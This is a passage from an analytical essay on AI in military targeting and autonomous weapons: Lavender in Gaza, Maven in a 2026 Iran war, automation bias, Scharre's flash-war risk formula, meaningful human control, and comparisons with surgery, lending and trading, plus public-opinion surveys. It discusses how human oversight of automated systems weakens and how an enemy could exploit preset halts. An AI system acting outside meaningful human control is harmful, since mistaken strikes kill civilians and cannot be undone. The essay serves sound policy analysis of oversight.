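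In other experiments, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. This may not hold for an officer approving a distant strike, who often can see only what the system supplies.

### Lavender

Critics of military AI worry mostly about how much time an officer has for each target. None of these experiments varied that time realistically. The critics' main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, as the NZ Herald reported.

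Most of the allegations about Israel's use of AI in Gaza come from an investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises the allegation that the military used an AI system called Lavender to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, although about 10% of its identifications were wrong. If both figures are right, some 3,000 people were on the list by mistake. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites claims that officers spent less than a minute checking each target. It suggests that the causes were a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue.

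The Israeli military disputes this. It told *The Guardian* that it "does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives" and said it uses only tools that help analysts organise intelligence. Informed Comment (2024) notes that the newspaper then published a video in which a senior intelligence official described using machine learning to help find Hamas targets. The claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is weaker. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think it was probably wrong. They think the results reflected how much certainty commanders chose to require.

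That would shift the responsibility without solving the problem. If commanders accept everyone who scores above 70% instead of 90%, the list gets longer and a larger share of it is wrong, even if every officer follows the rules. The institution would then be over-relying on the system, and training officers to resist automation bias would do little to correct that.

The number of targets doesn't by itself explain a check of under a minute. Checking 30,000 targets takes 500 hours at one minute each and 30,000 hours at an hour each. The longer checks would need about 15 people working full time for a year, which a large army could supply. If the checks really were that short, somebody decided that speed mattered more than thoroughness.

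The *NZ Herald* also described officers' complaints that reports to senior leaders omitted how the intelligence had been obtained, including whether human analysts had produced it. This bears on *Black Box Warfare* because commanders can't be averse to a recommendation's software origin if they don't know about it.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, when it attacked Iran in 2026. Maven combines data from many sensors and helps people find and choose targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an earlier demonstration, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

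A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent on each, because teams can work in parallel and planners may have picked many of the targets before the war. The number of people matters more. Twenty people working around the clock could give each of 1,000 targets about 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each one 48 hours. Much of the old work was presumably moving information around, which software can take over safely. But some of it was people looking at the same evidence and occasionally noticing that something was wrong, and nobody has published how much of that checking was lost.

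Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the approval means much. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they argued at a hearing in Washington in September that the software may produce targets faster than people can check them. Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment in Gaza look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible.

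On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed civilians, including children. *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, a commentary in Global Security Review, argues that AI was probably not to blame and that the likely cause was outdated intelligence, which didn't show how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard compound. It also says that people had validated the strike using satellite imagery. If that account is right, a human check took place and failed. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look for newer information, much as the Patriot crew needed evidence that the computer hadn't already used.

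Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias, worries about the number of targets AI can find. The laws of war forbid some attacks but never require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back, partly because they couldn't find more targets. He imagines a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI that identifies 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every target were correctly identified and every officer's trust in the system were perfectly calibrated, the destruction could be far greater. As a remedy, he considers allowing AI-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. He presents the argument as theory and says it is unknown whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

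### What survey tasks cannot reproduce

The experimental results and the critics' reports could both be accurate, because they come from different conditions. The cadets finished their survey in about 12 minutes, while an officer in a targeting cell may review files for weeks, on little sleep, for a commander who wants more targets.

The advice in the aircraft task was wrong half the time. A system that an army fields should be right far more often, and people tend to check reliable systems less. The cadets' rate of automation bias was low, but it might rise after a month of using software that was wrong only 2% of the time.

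Higher stakes could make people rely on the software more or less. In the Israeli experiments, officers became warier of it as the expected harm to civilians rose, and real deaths might make them warier still. But the Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so firing seemed the cautious choice. A soldier whose friends have just been killed may also weigh a civilian's life differently from a soldier filling in a questionnaire.

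Surveys also test people one at a time. On the *Vincennes*, the false report that the aircraft was descending seemed more credible because four people made it, and an officer who suggested that it might be an airliner failed to persuade the others. The aircraft task also left out errors of omission, so it can't show whether soldiers overlook a threat, or a school, that the software failed to mark.

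A long exercise would be a better test. An army could plant files with known errors among the genuine ones, vary how many files each officer has to clear in a shift, and record how many errors they catch and how long they spend on each file. If the critics are right, officers should catch a smaller share of the errors as the quota rises, even if they say they distrust the software.

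## What the comparison between weapons, surgery and banking shows

In debates about autonomous weapons, some people argue that machines could be trusted with weapons because they already handle surgery and money. Others treat failures in one field as a warning to the rest. Both arguments depend on how similar the fields are in the ways that matter for trust.

### The argument from familiar machines

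The Week's opinion piece *How killer robots will save us all* compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which also make many people uneasy. It argues that because robots don't get tired, scared or angry, refusing to use them will lead to more deaths once they judge threats better than soldiers do.

The law professors Anderson and Waxman make a more limited comparison in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They call the automation of weapons inevitable, partly because technology in general is becoming more automated, from self-driving cars to high-frequency trading. In *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars* (2015), they include robotic surgery among the fields where machines are gradually taking over decisions. They may be right about the trend, but it doesn't show that these machines are reliable.

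The argument also overstates how autonomous machines are in operating rooms. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) judged in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* that surgical robots were less autonomous than weapons. Air defences that can fire by themselves have existed since at least the 1980s. Surgery therefore doesn't provide the long record of successful autonomy that the argument needs. Finance has a longer record, but it includes the Knight Capital failure and the flash crash.

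Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes per decision than a soldier, it may make more in total. Suppose software cuts the share of wrong targets from 10% to 5%, but an army that used to carry out 100 strikes now carries out 1,000. The number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50. A patient having a gallbladder removed doesn't face this problem, because a more accurate robot doesn't increase the number of operations the patient needs.

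### Trading crashes as a warning

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes the best-known version of the reverse argument. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) uses the flash crash to show what can happen when competing automated systems interact faster than people can react. Competitors don't share their algorithms, so nobody can test them together beforehand. Foreign Policy (2018) calls the military equivalent a "flash war". According to a review by AI and Faith, Scharre draws a similar warning from Knight Capital.

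He doesn't claim that autonomous weapons would fail often. His concern is how much damage one could do before somebody stopped it. In a simplified version of his account, the number of wrong targets attacked is

N × min(r × t, m)

where N is the number of weapons with the same fault, r is how many wrong targets each attacks per minute, t is the time in minutes until somebody stops them, and m is the number of missiles each carries.

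Suppose a faulty air-defence battery carries 16 missiles and fires one at a friendly aircraft every five minutes. If its crew stops it after 20 minutes, it will have fired at four aircraft. If ten batteries share the fault and nobody can reach them, they will fire all 160 of their missiles at friendly aircraft. If a person must approve each shot and realises the mistake after the first, the total is one. Scharre thinks human control had this effect with Patriot in 2003, when people failed to prevent two mistaken shootings but stopped many more from following.

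The formula also shows where the comparison with trading is weak. A battery runs out of missiles, while Knight's software could keep sending orders as long as exchanges accepted them. Missiles and drones also take time to travel, so a war is unlikely to unfold in milliseconds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that fighting too fast for people to control might be several decades away. However, mistaken killings can't be reversed, whereas most share prices recovered within half an hour of the flash crash. An attack can also provoke retaliation, which the formula leaves out.

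### Borrowing a standard of control from weapons

Ficuciello and colleagues apply the idea of "meaningful human control" to surgery. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013. The group argued that involving a person is not enough if that person "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on". To have meaningful control, people need enough time and information to make a judgment and act on it.

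What this requires of a surgeon depends on what the robot does.

| What the robot does | What the surgeon needs |
|---|---|
| Copies her movements | Nothing extra, because she controls every step |
| Resists or corrects her movements | Time and information to overrule it |
| Carries out a task she has chosen | Enough attention to notice trouble and step in |
| Proposes a plan | An understanding of its reasons and of the alternatives |

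The demands also vary within a field. A surgeon has to watch a robot that sews intestine more closely than one that mills bone, because intestine moves with breathing and blood flow, whereas bone is rigid and the robot's software can measure it in advance.

The standard can conflict with the patient's interests. A robot that joins tiny blood vessels automatically could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that only a few specialists can do now. But if only those specialists can tell when the robot is going wrong, less experienced surgeons can't supervise it properly. In an emergency such as a burst aneurysm, a robot might stop the bleeding sooner if it didn't wait for approval. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that surgeons might then give up control of that one task. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini,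 2024) again discusses microsurgery and emergencies as possible conflicts between control and benefit.

This comparison works better than the argument from familiar machines because it doesn't rely on one machine's reliability as evidence about another's. In both fields, the question is whether the person in charge could really have stopped the action. Even with time and information, that person may still decide badly. In the experiment with suggested cutting lines, surgeons looking at still images accepted most of the wrong lines.

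### Whether a weapon can be trusted like a tool

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that people can't trust autonomous weapons in the same way they trust tools. This challenges the comparison with credit models and bone-cutting robots, which assumes that people trust all three in the same way. People can trust a tool if it is predictable and reliable. A truly autonomous weapon would not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war, so soldiers would need something closer to the trust they have in one another, based on an understanding of the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks say that the way armed forces buy weapons, train with them and deploy them gives soldiers no chance to develop this trust.

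In The Electrochemical Society's *Finding Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies*, Danks says his wife sometimes surprises him, although he understands why she acts as she does. Similarly, a soldier might not know where a weapon will go next but know that it holds fire when its confidence is low.

Others see less need for this kind of trust. RUSI's *Trust in AI* defines trust as expectations about a system's behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality, but adds that military organisation and leadership matter as well as performance. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability should limit how, when and where armies use autonomous weapons, but that it doesn't justify a general conclusion about all of them.

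Understanding a weapon's dispositions can't replace a record of its performance. A soldier who believes a weapon holds fire when uncertain still needs evidence that it does, and that it registers uncertainty when it should. In a narrow setting, predictability may be enough. Scharre thinks armed forces could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles where there are no civilians, such as undersea. Roff and Danks's argument is more persuasive for a weapon that moves among civilians and chooses its own targets.

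Predictability also carries a risk in war. A surgeon wants to be able to predict a robot's next movement, but if soldiers can predict what a weapon will do, the enemy may be able to predict it too and trick the weapon.

### Where the fields differ

The table treats lending and trading separately because they differ from each other almost as much as they differ from surgery.

| | Surgery | Lending | Trading | Weapons |
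|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon do users learn of an error? | At once for heavy bleeding, months later for a missed tumour | Months or years after a bad loan, never after a wrong rejection | Within seconds for a runaway program | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes never |
| Can anyone undo it? | Sometimes, with another operation | Often, with money or a new decision | Partly, if an exchange cancels trades | Not if it kills someone |
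| Does an opponent try to cause errors? | Rarely | Yes, fraudsters | Yes, market manipulators | Yes, the enemy |
| Can one fault spread? | To every robot with the same software | To every applicant the model scores | To other firms within minutes | To every weapon of the same type |
| Whom does it harm? | The patient | The applicant or the bank | The firm and other investors | Civilians, soldiers or the user's own side |
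| Did they consent? | Usually, before the operation | To applying, perhaps not to the model | To market risk in general | Civilians did not |
| How long is there to override? | Less than a second to several minutes | Hours or days | Often less than a second | Seconds for an incoming missile, hours or days for a planned strike |

Weapons decisions vary in how much time they allow, so they don't all belong at one end of the comparison. A military officer reviewing a planned strike may have as much time as a loan officer, while a missile-defence crew may have less than a surgeon. A lesson from lending about reviewing files might therefore help the military officer but not the crew.

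### When stopping is safe

Needless halts do little enough harm in financial markets to be routine, but a missile defence that switched itself off as often would be useless. Scharre reports that exchanges' automatic pauses came into effect more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

The threshold formula used for trading firms also applies in the other fields. The harm figures below for trading are the ones used earlier, and those for the other fields are invented.

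| System | Harm from stopping a working system | Harm from letting a faulty one continue | Stop if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | $50,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Robot halfway through joining an artery | Severe bleeding | Equally severe bleeding | 50% |
| Missile defence during an attack | 30 deaths | 10 deaths | 75% |
| Software choosing targets that can wait a day | Almost none | 10 deaths | Almost 0% |

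A robot that froze while joining an artery could kill the patient unless someone could control the bleeding and finish the operation. Ficuciello and colleagues point out that surgeons can take over most tasks that robots now do, but some microsurgery is at or beyond the limit of human skill. For those tasks, designers would have to give the robot a safe way to pause, such as clamping the vessel before it stops.

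A targeting system that recommends buildings to attack next week is more like a trading program than a missile defence system, because a needless pause does the army little harm. The case for automatic halts is therefore much stronger for planned strikes than for missile defence, though both are weapons.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes a military version of the trading pauses that exchanges adopted after the flash crash. AI systems would automatically lose some of their freedom to act when fighting passed a preset intensity. Scharre doubts that markets offer an easy model, because a regulator can halt every trader at once but nobody can call "time out" in a war. A halt installed by one side would restrain only that side, and an enemy who knew the threshold could step up an attack to trigger it.

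Limits set in advance carry over better from one field to another. An army can restrict how much ammunition an autonomous weapon carries, where it can go and how long it operates. According to Scharre, these limits reduce the damage from a fault even if nobody notices it, and they don't require the enemy's cooperation. Surgical robots can have similar limits. The STAR robot, which sewed intestines in an anaesthetised pig, had a force sensor to keep it from pulling the thread too tight.

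### Records and second opinions

Giving a system more authority as its record grows makes sense when future cases resemble past ones. Patients' anatomy varies, but it doesn't change in response to a surgical robot. Fraudsters adapt to a credit model, though a bank can watch its losses and retrain the model. An enemy may save a new trick for the day it will do the most damage, so a weapon's perfect record in exercises is weaker evidence than an equally long record in surgery. Armies also go years without fighting, and what they learn in one war may not apply to the next.

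Despite these differences, independent evidence is valuable in all three fields. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He knew the system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Radar operators, who should have been able to see the missiles, told him they saw nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

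Petrov's radar reports came from different equipment than the warning he was judging. A surgeon who touches a landmark with her instrument, or a loan officer who calls an employer, also gets evidence that the software did not supply. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado had only a check that the computer had already used.

Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%. That much doubt justified his choice if reporting a false alarm was much more dangerous than failing to report a real attack. A false report might have started a nuclear war, whereas reporting a real attack would not have stopped the five missiles. Scharre cautions that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done. People also remember Petrov because he was right, but an officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night.

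### What the public supports

If trust spread from one use of AI to another, public support for different uses should tend to rise together. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) reports that some commentators expect acceptance of AI in health care and vehicles to increase acceptance of military systems, but calls the evidence mixed.

In autumn 2018, researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults about four kinds of autonomous system. They asked another 1,000 the same questions in autumn 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives the share who were somewhat or very supportive.

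| Use | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 48% | 50% |
| Surgery | 45% | 38% |
| Weapons | 41% | 31% |
| Cyber defence | 58% | 47% |

The small rise for vehicles could be due to chance. The researchers had thought fear of infection might make people more supportive of machines that replace human contact, but support for autonomous surgery fell. However, in 2020, people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 supported autonomous surgery more than other people did.

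The results give the spill-over idea only limited support. People who said they had more experience with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence in both years. For weapons, this link appeared in 2018 but not in 2020. The two surveys sampled different people, and one took place during a pandemic, so they can't show conclusively how attitudes spread.

*Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 1,008 Americans about imaginary AI systems for driving, surgery, armed drones, police surveillance and social media moderation. The researchers varied how accurate and autonomous each system was and who regulated it. People rated how much they supported using the system and how much they trusted it.

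Support was higher than trust for all five uses of AI, by 0.045 to 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.047 for surgery and 0.054 for armed drones. Kreps and colleagues call this a paradox. Their second experiment suggests that people may support AI more than they trust it because they think the benefits outweigh the risks, fear missing out, see AI as an efficient substitute for human work or expect later versions to be safer.

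People can support something they don't fully trust without contradicting themselves, as the loan officer does when he signs a rejection he doubts. Support and trust are also different things, so a rating of 4 for support and 3 for trust doesn't show that support is too high. The experiment measured support for using AI, and people may act differently when a hospital offers them a robot.

Accuracy mattered more to people than what the system was for. Raising accuracy from 85% to 99% increased support by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Support for AI in surgery and armed drones did not differ detectably from support for AI in self-driving cars, although an error rate that is tolerable in one use may be disastrous in another.

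### How a stated error rate changes minds

Rosendorf and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how much opposition to autonomous weapons depends on beliefs about mistakes. In June 2022, they told 999 Americans about a commander planning a drone strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Participants chose between a remotely piloted drone and one that selected its own target.

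With no information about errors, 7% of people chose the autonomous drone over the piloted one. When the researchers said both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled, which corresponds to about 13%. When they said the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which corresponds to roughly 60%. A larger advantage made no clear further difference.

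Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths didn't increase support. In a separate survey, most people thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred. Evidence that concern for human dignity mattered was limited.

Another 300 people guessed the risk of misidentification themselves, with no record to base their guesses on. On average they put it at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who expected the autonomous drone to make fewer mistakes were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted one.

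These experiments predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to opinion now. Newer surveys often cover a single field. For example, the ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes two national surveys in which most people were reluctant to let AI diagnose them but saw potential in it for detecting cancer. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude that trust in AI "is not one thing" and varies between systems, people and situations.

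### Why support is not calibration

These surveys can't show whether people's trust is calibrated, because an imaginary drone or surgical robot has no performance to compare that trust with. If 60% of people support autonomous surgery, that figure is the same whether the robot a hospital later buys fails one patient in ten or one in 10,000.

Participants in Rosendorf and colleagues' study responded sensibly to the numbers they received, but they could not check them. A government could win the same support without making the weapon more reliable, by announcing a false error rate or a true one from exercises that left out the hardest cases.

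Public support can still matter as a form of permission. Voters have a say in what their hospitals, banks and armed forces do, and people who answer a question about robotic surgery may one day be patients. But only Americans were asked to choose between the drones, although the people at risk from a mistake were Nigerian villagers.
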